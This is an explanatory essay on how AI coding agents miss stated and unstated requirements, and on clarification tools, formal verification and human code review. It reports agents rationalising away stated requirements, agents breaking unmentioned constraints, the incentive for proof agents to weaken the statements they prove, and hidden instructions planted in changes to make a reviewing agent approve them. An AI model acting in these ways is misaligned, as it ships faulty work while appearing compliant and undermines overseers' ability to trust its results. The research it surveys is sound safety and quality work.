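Agents also break requirements that somebody did write down, and the result can look the same as if nobody had. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one way this happens. In specification satisficing, an agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement, then settles for one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable.

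Rule 3 allows one refund per order. An agent might consider locking the order during a payment so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed, then leave the lock out. Wang and Zhang sorted the reasons for such choices into four types and counted them in two models' reports on 113 programming tasks.

| Type of reason | How an agent might excuse the missing lock | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
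|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | Two requests at the same moment count as one refund | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Customers won't send two requests at once | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | Catching most duplicates is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | A lock would slow refunds down, and the owner wants them fast | 13 | 23 |

In one real task, the program had to preserve certain data while repairing the rest. The agent first considered a design that did so, then chose one that could overwrite the data it was meant to preserve, reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its solution failed two of the 69 tests.

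GPT-5.6-Luna reported such choices in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The agents made these reports before writing any code, and some choices were still undecided, so the counts don't show how many faults ended up in the finished programs.

Asking GPT-5.6-Luna to look for mistakes in its plan hardly helped. It solved 44.2% of the tasks, compared with 43.4% without the request. Wang and Zhang got better results by asking the agent to advise the task's writers on where the wording might need to change. The agent then reported its doubtful choices more readily, and after checking each one against the original task, it solved 49.6%.

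If the refund program lacks the lock, rule 3 already covers the case, so the owner doesn't need a fourth rule. A test with two simultaneous requests would expose the fault.

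## Can AI find out what people left unsaid?

The owner would have said no at once if asked whether a $2,400 refund should go out before a person had looked at it. An AI system that raises such a case before release can therefore turn an unspoken wish into a written rule before any money is lost. It can show the owner examples, ask questions, list its own assumptions, or turn a vague wish into a statement that a machine can check.

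### One round with the owner

Rule 2 reads "Refund only within 30 days". Confirmation by example might go like this:

1. The AI writes several versions of the refund program from the three written rules.
2. It runs them all on the same invented requests and looks for one on which they disagree.
3. It finds a customer who bought a $40 lamp on June 1, received it on July 6 and asked for a refund on July 7. Version A counts from the purchase, gets 36 days and refuses. Version B counts from delivery, gets one day and pays.
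4. It shows the owner the two results, without any code, and asks which is right. The owner can also answer "neither".
5. The owner picks B.
6. The AI discards A and proposes a new rule: "The 30 days begin on the day of delivery." The owner approves it.
7. The lamp becomes a permanent test.

Both versions satisfied the rules as written, so the owner's choice added information that the AI didn't have.

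*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that works in much this way. It picks inputs for which its candidate programs give different results, asks the user whether a proposed result is right, and drops the candidates that conflict with the answer. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a user who wants the shared elements of two lists. Asked whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2], the user says no, so the system lists each shared element only once. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested the system with only 15 programmers, on small programming problems. According to Lahiri, they judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with it and 40% without it.

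The AI can also show the owner a prototype. It could run the new program on last year's orders without paying anyone, and list the decisions with the largest refunds first. If a customer returned a sofa that year, the owner will see "$2,400, paid after one second" and object before any money is actually paid. The list won't reveal the problem if nobody returned anything expensive that year.

### Choosing which questions to ask

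The AI could also have asked the owner directly when the 30 days begin. Asking is easy, but it is hard to pick the few questions that matter. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, propose a method for this:

1. The AI lists as many questions as it can think of, each with two plausible answers.
2. It removes questions that have nothing to do with the program's behaviour. It also removes those that the request already answers, but only if it can quote the words that settle them.
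3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most programs in each group agree on a result and the two groups' results differ.
5. It asks up to five of the surviving questions, one at a time, and skips any that an earlier answer has settled.

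Writing three programs per answer guards against bugs. An earlier system, *ClarifyGPT* (2023), also looked for programs that disagreed, but programs can disagree because one has a bug, and ClarifyGPT asked many needless questions.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on programming exercises from which annotators had deleted one to three details. GPT-5.5's questions covered about 15% of the missing details when it only had the option to ask, and about 37% with CONTRA. For every 100 missing details, the method added roughly 22 questions that matched one of them and 26 that did not. Some of those 26 may have been sensible, since the annotators counted only questions about what they had deleted.

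### Listing assumptions for a person to reject

A coding agent settles many questions by itself and never mentions them. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, present a tool that puts these decisions in front of a developer before the agent writes any code:

1. The agent reads the project without changing it and writes a plan.
2. It rereads the plan to find assumptions that it relied on but didn't state.
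3. It labels each assumption with its support, which may be something in the code, a named outside source, a check it will run later, or nothing. If it has neither evidence from the code nor a planned check, it must say what follows if the assumption is false.
4. It lists the sources it couldn't inspect.
5. The developer rejects assumptions, comments on the plan or adds criteria, and the agent revises it.
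6. The agent starts coding only after the developer accepts the plan.

For the refund program, one entry might read: "Refunds of any size go out automatically. We found no evidence for this. If it is false, large sums will leave the account without review." An owner who read it would probably object.

Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. They corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with Waypoint and 7 times without it, and asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with it and 6 times without. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 without it. Nearly all the developers said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but they did no better on a comprehension quiz.

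With Waypoint, agents kept more of what the developers had asked for in their reviews (31 of 33 commitments, compared with 11 of 18 without it). But the study doesn't show that Waypoint leads to better software, because every feature passed the researchers' tests, both the 32 built from plans and the 16 built without one. One passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile parts.

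### Turning a wish into something a machine can check

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for the automatic translation of informal intent into checkable specifications. These range from single tests to complete descriptions of a program:

| Form | In the refund program | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The lamp delivered on July 6 qualifies for a refund on July 7 | It runs the program on this one case |
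| Code contract | Every refund the program pays is for a request made within 30 days of delivery | It checks the statement each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | No possible sequence of requests leads to two refunds for one order | A verifier tries to prove it for all inputs |
| Domain-specific language | The whole refund policy, in a notation made for such policies | A tool generates the program from it |

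An owner would probably approve the code contract in the table, since it reads like the agreed rule. But a program that never pays any refunds would also satisfy it, because the contract limits which refunds are allowed without requiring that customers who qualify get one.

Experts make this mistake too. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It was meant to define the common elements of two lists, but it required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none repeat, so an empty result always satisfied it. An automatic check found the flaw. The check takes a case with a known right answer, replaces the answer with a wrong one, and tests whether the specification rejects it. If the lamp's $40 refund is changed to a refusal, the contract in the table still holds, so the contract is too weak.

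The owner has to supply some correct answers for that check to start from. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that no tool can confirm that a formula matches what the user meant, because only the user knows what that was.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

In early work, agents hardly ever asked about missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models went ahead with incomplete requests unless told to interact, although interacting improved their results by up to 74%. Newer models do ask, but they still miss a lot of what people leave unsaid.

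In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks, such as a missing value or two instructions that contradict each other. AI agents could ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 67–85% of the tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information, but 1–9% when they had to ask for what was missing.

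That collapse makes the agents look worse at noticing gaps than they were. They asked about 24–36% of the gaps, but had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with an independent 36% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in fewer than 2% of tasks (0.36⁴).

Many gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. In a companion set of database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A team that lets its agent ask questions only at the start will miss some important questions.

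*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the exercises for CONTRA, found that strong programming models weren't necessarily good at clarifying requests. Extra reasoning helped them little in spotting ambiguities, and they did worse when a request had more gaps.

Agents were least likely to ask about the kind of gap that let the sofa through. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 general computer tasks and removed different kinds of information from the instructions. When the goal was missing, the agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs. When a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening certain private files, they asked in only 4.9%. They finished the task in 77.5% of those runs, about as often as with full instructions, so finishing gave no sign that anything was wrong. None of the finished runs obeyed the missing constraint. The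 researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach, so agents may do better in everyday work.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents vague instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting "the old one" when several things matched. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. The researchers attribute this to "Which of these three?" being an easy question to form, whereas agents had nothing so concrete to ask about when the purpose was vague. Danger barely affected the agents, which acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% where it would hit a shared or live system. The models were mostly small, and the surrounding tool also affected how often they asked. One model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and in 10.5% in another tool, possibly because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask the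 user questions.

The phrase could mean either the purchase date or the delivery date, so an agent has a fair chance of asking which is meant. It has less reason to ask about sofas, because nothing in the three rules points to them.

### How much does an answer help?

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs on Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then built the software without further help. For two models, the researchers also measured results when the agent asked no questions and when it had the full requirements from the start.

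| Model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Missing information lowered the share of tasks that passed every acceptance test, and asking questions recovered more than half of that loss. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, reached 67% when it asked questions.

These gains probably overstate what a shop could expect. The agents had explicit instructions to ask questions, including about technical details such as how to start the program and what input it takes. Without those details, even good software could fail the tests. The client answering the agents was another AI, which had the complete requirements in writing. A real owner has no such document to consult when the agent asks about something the owner has never considered.

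In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request came in the first quarter of the conversation. Clients may have revealed some of the later ones because they had seen part of the work.

### Reading the record of an agent's steps

If the agent neither asks questions nor lists its assumptions, its records may still contain traces of them. These records can include the files it opened, the commands it ran, its changes and tests, and any reasoning it wrote down. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, proposed examining them as part of quality assurance.

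Suppose the record for the refund program shows that the agent searched the order database for a delivery date, found none, and used the purchase date instead. It then wrote tests that also count from that date. The finished code contains only a purchase date, and every test passes. Someone who reads the record can see that the agent made a choice and ask the owner about it. Wang and Zhang, who studied how agents persuade themselves to disregard stated requirements, also point out that an agent can reason from conclusions that the task never stated.

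The Fraunhofer researchers draw on industrial projects, including one to move more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. If the new program behaves differently from the old one, the record might help show whether the agent overlooked, misunderstood or badly copied the old behaviour, and each of these mistakes needs a different fix.

This is a proposal, and no experiment yet shows that it works. According to the proposal, such records alone can't establish that a decision was justified, that the outcome is acceptable or that a repair will be effective. The order of events doesn't prove what caused a fault, and an agent's written explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its result. Because nobody can read every step, the proposal is to choose which decisions to review using criteria such as the possible damage, how weak the evidence is and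 how hard the decision would be to undo.

### Who can turn a proposal into a requirement?

All of these methods need a person's attention, which is limited. Five of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed before designing Waypoint had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". To avoid this, Waypoint treats every assumption that the developer doesn't reject as accepted. This saves a lot of clicking, but a developer can approve the line about refunds of any size without having read it. An explicit question is worth the interruption when a decision moves money or deletes data.

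The person who answers also needs the right to decide. In the Waypoint study, one developer was planning a feature for recovering deleted bookmarks and asked for a 30-day limit on how long bookmarks stay in the trash. The agent built it, and the finished program showed users how many days remained before automatic deletion. In a real company, the product's owner or a lawyer might have to decide how long users can recover their data.

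An AI can propose a good rule, such as holding every refund above $1,000 until a person approves it, though the rule remains a proposal until someone entitled to set the shop's policy adopts it. If a new employee tells the AI that refunds under $5,000 can go out without approval, the AI has an answer, but the owner still hasn't agreed to that limit. Felder and colleagues recommend recording where each commitment in a plan came from. The owner could then see that the $5,000 limit was the employee's idea and overrule it before the program goes live.

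## Does a mathematical proof remove the need for a human judge?

Once the owner has adopted a rule, an AI system can try to prove that the refund program will never break it. This method, called formal verification, needs a specification written in logic, a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification in every permitted case, and a small program that checks the proof.

### A proof about refunds

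Rule 3 allows one refund per order. Suppose the program enforces it with a list of refunded orders. The program rejects any request for an order on the list. Otherwise it adds the order to the list and pays.

Testers can't try every sequence of requests, but a proof can cover them all with an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever happens. The invariant here is that the program has paid no order more than once, and every order it has paid is on the list.

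1. Before the first request, the program has paid nothing, so the invariant is true.
2. Suppose it is true and a request arrives for an order on the list. The program refuses, nothing changes, and the invariant is still true.
3. Suppose it is true and a request arrives for an order that isn't on the list. The invariant implies that the program hasn't paid this order yet. The program lists it and pays once, so the invariant is still true.

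The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests. To have a machine check this argument, somebody writes it in a language such as Lean or Rocq, where every step has to follow from fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of the best uses of language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the AI tries again. Writing the proof is safe to hand over to AI because the check is independent and takes little effort.

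However, the proof assumes that the program handles one request at a time, that the list never loses an entry, and that one instruction to pay moves the money only once. A lost reply from the payment service can therefore still lead to a double payment, even though the proof is valid.

### What people still have to trust

| What people trust | How it can fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
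| The proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof | A second checker, written independently |
| The description of the machine | The real processor or operating system behaves differently | Comparing the description with real machines |
| The link to the running program | The proof is about an inaccurate copy of the program, or the compiler adds a fault | Proving properties of the compiled program itself |
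| The specification | It permits results that nobody wants | Testing the specification, and asking the people concerned |

A bug in the proof checker is the smallest worry. Lean (2026), the project behind one of these languages, points out that disagreements between independent checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

The link to the running program is easier to get wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a data store, implements Raft, a published method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned more or less the description in the Raft paper's appendix. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code, so a proof based on it would have been about the paper's version of Raft.

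Verifying the compiled program avoids this problem. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that it also removes the need to trust the compiler.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest project of this kind so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes.

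EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that used existing fuzz tests as their specifications. For each of 239 fuzz tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

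The proofs have limits:

- They cover the parts of each library that the fuzz test calls.
- Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory.
- The machine code is for RISC-V, a processor design far less common than the x86 chips in most PCs.
- Linux appears in the proofs as a mathematical description.

Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proof covers the patched version of any library that needed a patch, so people running the old version don't benefit until they update. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that it could not prove, so the 123 libraries include only the successes.

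Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

That is a much lower cost, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires for every input, while Claude's 239 proofs show only that nothing crashes. A library could return a wrong answer every time and still satisfy most specifications of that kind. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about such faults, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures automated tools detect.

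### Correct and beside the point

A sorting routine is the standard example. A programmer might specify only that the output list must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it and shows what a useless program could still return for the list 3, 1, 2.

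| Specification | A program that satisfies it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in order | Return nothing | (empty) |
| It has as many items as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it comes from the input | Repeat the smallest item | 1, 1, 1 |
| It has each item as often as the input does | Sort the list | 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification is right for sorting numbers. But if the shop sorts its orders by date, the specification still allows the program to rearrange orders from the same day, which may or may not matter.

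The three refund rules look like this in logic, for any refund *r* and any other refund *s*:

- amount(*r*) = amount_paid(order(*r*))
- request_day(*r*) − purchase_day(order(*r*)) ≤ 30
- order(*r*) ≠ order(*s*)

Suppose the refund form has a box for a card number, and the program sends the money to whatever card the customer types in. Anyone who finds an order number on a discarded receipt can then collect the refund. The program still obeys all three rules, and a proof that it does would be correct, because none of the formulas mentions a card. The missing rule is one line, card(*r*) = card_used(order(*r*)), but someone has to realize that the card matters before they can write it.

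The main theorem about a verified compression program, quoted on the blog kirancodes, is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. This is a useful guarantee, but a program that leaves the data unchanged would also satisfy it, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller.

A specification can also be trivially true because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that was asked to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A theorem about refunds for orders delivered before the shop existed would be provable for the same reason.

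### How often are specifications wrong?

Experts get specifications wrong surprisingly often. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written specification in Lean. An AI has to write its own specification from the English description and prove it equivalent to the human one.

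On its first attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 managed this for 59 of the 161 problems. The other 102 failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Problems |
|---|---|
| The human specification was wrong | 66 |
| Both were defensible readings of the English | 22 |
| Claude's specification was wrong | 9 |
| Both were wrong | 1 |
| Claude ran out of time | 4 |

After further runs, the audit found that 80 of the human-written specifications, about half, were arguably wrong. The benchmark's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Many of the faulty specifications were too weak.

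According to the same audit, three AI agents wrote a valid specification for 87–99% of the problems when given several attempts. These rates are probably too high, because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work. The problems are also short exercises.

Results are worse on harder material. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. They also cite a test of writing formal models of real systems, in which the leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax and around 46% on matching the actual code.

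The 22 defensible disagreements are the ones a better model can't settle. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write down every admissible reading of the problems it hadn't yet matched. Among the 80 problems whose human specification was sound, matches rose only from 61 to 65. "Refund within 30 days" is ambiguous in the same way, and an AI can't use intent formalization to find out which date the owner had in mind.

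### Testing a specification

People can test a specification before anyone starts a proof. They can look for one realistic case that meets all of the specification's assumptions, a simple check that would have immediately exposed the flaw in the arithmetic example. They can also try known answers, as in the earlier check that swaps a right answer for a wrong one.

Automated tests miss many faulty specifications, however. An earlier study used random inputs to look for them in CLEVER and flagged 18, while the audit found 80.

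A stricter check is to write a second specification independently and prove the two equivalent. A failed proof can reveal a mistake or an ambiguity, as it did in CLEVER. A successful proof is less conclusive, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found that CLEVER's scoring accepts such pairs.

If the specification describes how an existing system behaves, a tester can compare the verified program with that system. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the researchers compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

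For new software, Krentsel and colleagues recommend looking for programs that meet the requirements but defeat their purpose. AI makes this much more practical because it can write such a program and prove that it meets the specification. The owner can then react to a statement like "This version pays any card the customer types in, and it obeys all your rules" without reading any logic.

### Faults outside the proof

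Even with a good specification, the proof may cover only part of the software. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, over a decade of experience with verified cryptography, bugs kept appearing in the unverified code around the proved code, such as the wrappers other programs use to call it. Large verified components stayed free of bugs. Developers and users often found the bugs in the unverified code through ordinary review and testing.

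Cryspen makes such libraries, so it has an interest in this account, and it was answering a critic. A week earlier, Symbolic Software (2026) had published five vulnerabilities in three of Cryspen's libraries. The two companies disagree sharply about how the matter was handled. Regardless of that dispute, a customer who installs a library also gets the wrappers.

Calling software "verified" can obscure what was proved. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim that developers had proved the "correctness" of certain instructions in SP1, a virtual machine, and concluded that "soundness" was the more accurate word. Roughly, the proofs showed that the machine would not accept a wrong result, but not that it would always accept a right one. They also assumed that other parts of the machine worked.

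Widely trusted tools can also be faulty. Rust is a programming language whose compiler is supposed to guarantee that ordinary code never touches invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, December 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Claude to prove this guarantee and got dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has freed it. A proof about Rust source code that assumes the compiler's guarantee holds could fail for the same reason.

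Attempting proofs was also useful for finding bugs. A proof attempt that fails can point to a fault, which anyone can then confirm by running the five-line program. This benefit doesn't require a complete specification.

### When the gaps do close

The 8-bit adder is the exception to the argument that nobody can certify that the requirement gap is closed. Krentsel and colleagues stipulate that people want only the output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 from it. The model gap closes too, because there are few possible inputs and the rules of Boolean logic don't change. A computer can try every pair of numbers in an instant, so this adder hardly needs a proof.

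Suppose a shop totals prices in cents using an adder specified to add modulo 256. A customer buys one item for $2.00 and another for $1.00. The adder computes (200 + 100) mod 256 = 44, so the shop charges 44 cents. The adder meets its specification, and the mistake is using it for money.

Real components resemble the adder when a fixed, public definition determines the right result and little else about their behaviour matters. Mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line that a schoolchild can understand, even though Andrew Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and took months to check, according to Anthropic's account of its own work on formalising the proof.

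Good candidates for proof in software include checksums, calendar arithmetic, the arithmetic in cryptography, and decoders for standard file formats. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel, which handles compressed data, follows its published standard. These cases are less clear-cut than the adder because code can produce the correct output and still cause harm. A small, valid compressed file can expand to a thousand times its size and exhaust a server's memory, and a cryptographic function can compute the right answer while its timing reveals the key.

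In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) expects people to build systems around components that are easy to verify. For example, the shop could calculate days and amounts in small proved functions and keep the decision about which refunds need a person's approval outside them.

### Reading specifications instead of code

Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. That seems right for a component like an adder. For the refund program, a proof means nobody has to read the code to check that it obeys the formulas, but somebody still has to judge whether the formulas are right and whether the assumptions hold in the shop.

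A mathematical proof usually leaves people much less to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a machine checks. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. These are about 1/250 the length of the proof, but at 50 lines a page they would still fill about 500 pages, in a notation that few programmers can read.

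Even a short specification can also be hard to judge, because the reader has to notice what it leaves out. The missing card, the empty list and the compressor that doesn't compress are all omissions. People who knew Lean well wrote CLEVER's specifications for short exercises, and half of those specifications were arguably wrong. The audit shows that a short formula can look right to an expert and still be wrong. It doesn't show that specifications are harder to judge than code, because it didn't ask anyone to review code for comparison.

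The agent that writes the proof should not be able to change the statement it is proving. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement. In AlphaProof Code, a person guides the writing of the specification, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved version.

The same control should cover assumptions. Suppose an agent can't prove that the refund program never pays twice, because the payment service sometimes loses a reply. The agent could finish the proof by assuming that replies always arrive. Someone who has dealt with the shop's bank would know to reject that assumption.

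## How well do people do the judging?

Suppose the shop requires one of its programmers to approve every change to the refund program. The rule makes the program safer only if the programmer stops some of the bad changes; otherwise it just adds a delay. Cuadron and Gupta calculated Youden's *J* for ten AI models but not for people, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

### What reviewers found before AI

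Code review started as a formal procedure. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described inspections with six stages, from planning to follow-up, that could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Most teams later moved to a lighter version, in which a colleague reads a change, leaves comments and approves it.

Researchers who studied the lighter form of code review found that it caught fewer serious faults than people assumed. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, summarises two studies from Microsoft. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird found that developers mainly wanted reviews to catch defects, but that most comments were about style, small improvements and what the code's author had meant to do. Two years later, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reached the conclusion that gives their paper its title, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Monperrus takes "bugs" here to mean deep faults in a program's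 logic. Reviews were better at spreading knowledge of the code through the team and keeping the code easy to maintain.

A typical reviewer of the mistyped refund rule might have asked the programmer to give the number 31 a descriptive name, without asking whether it should be 30.

Counting review comments shows what reviewers write about, but not what share of the faults they catch. A review can be well worth having even if nine of its comments are about style and only one identifies a fault that causes a double payment.

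### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Review has four goals: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Agents can serve all four at lower cost.
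2. When agents write the code, human review becomes a formality.
3. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so human review holds everything up.
4. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and for routine changes that is no longer worth it.

He concludes that an independent agent should approve routine changes. He ran no experiment of his own and relies on earlier research.

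Monperrus keeps human review for high-risk changes, new decisions about a system's architecture, regulated code for which a named person has to answer, and changes that are correct only if they meet requirements no agent has seen. The last exception is bigger than it looks, because to recognize such changes a team would have to know which unstated requirements each change might break. The $2,400 sofa refund belongs in this group, but nobody knew that until the money went out.

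### Can agents serve every goal of review?

Agents can clearly enforce style, and simpler tools did much of that before them.

Much of Monperrus's evidence on defects is about how well agents write fixes, rather than how well they review code. He points out that agents went from solving under 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, to over 70% in about two years. But BOBA-Bench showed that a model can be good at writing fixes and still be a poor reviewer.

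To reduce missed faults, he proposes having several agents review each change and requiring them to agree. This helps less if the agents tend to miss the same faults. He also concedes that nothing fully protects against an attacker who hides instructions in a change, telling the reviewing agent to approve it.

Monperrus would have agents pass on knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation with each change. These may well be better than a busy colleague's comments, but they help only if people read them. He accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation, and suggests making up for it with mentoring and pair programming, in which two people write code together.

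### Has human review become a formality?

Monperrus cites the 2015 Microsoft paper to support his claim that people rubber-stamp AI-written code, but the paper is older than coding agents. More recent studies are better evidence, though their results are mixed.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site that hosts code. About 61% got no review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. The low rate of human review partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by people.

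In those projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The study's category for all other human reviewing includes remarks like "thanks", so it doesn't measure how carefully people read the code.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people become less careful with practice. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

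Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people who have approved many harmless changes stop looking closely. As evidence, they emphasise that reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. But better code would also raise approvals and reduce comments, because reviewers comment mostly on problems. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. However, a reviewer's own experience predicted approvals better than the calendar date did, which is hard to explain by better agents alone.

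A third study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), used one software company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without commenting stayed at about 50%. Some of those reviewers may have read the change carefully and found nothing to say. But if silent approval is a formality, about half of the company's pull requests were already being approved as a formality before AI wrote much of its code.

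People seem to give AI-written changes at least as much attention as other changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) trusted AI-written pull requests less at first, but checked them in largely the same ways as human-written ones.

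Monperrus is right that much human review is cursory, but wrong to attribute this to AI having written the code. The amount of code seems to matter more.

### Can people keep up?

The strongest part of Monperrus's case concerns how well people do the judging. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change accepted from a human developer at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines of code. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes per month, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. Together, these increases mean each developer produced roughly three times as much code for others to read (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and Meta began to let an automated system approve some low-risk changes.

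At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

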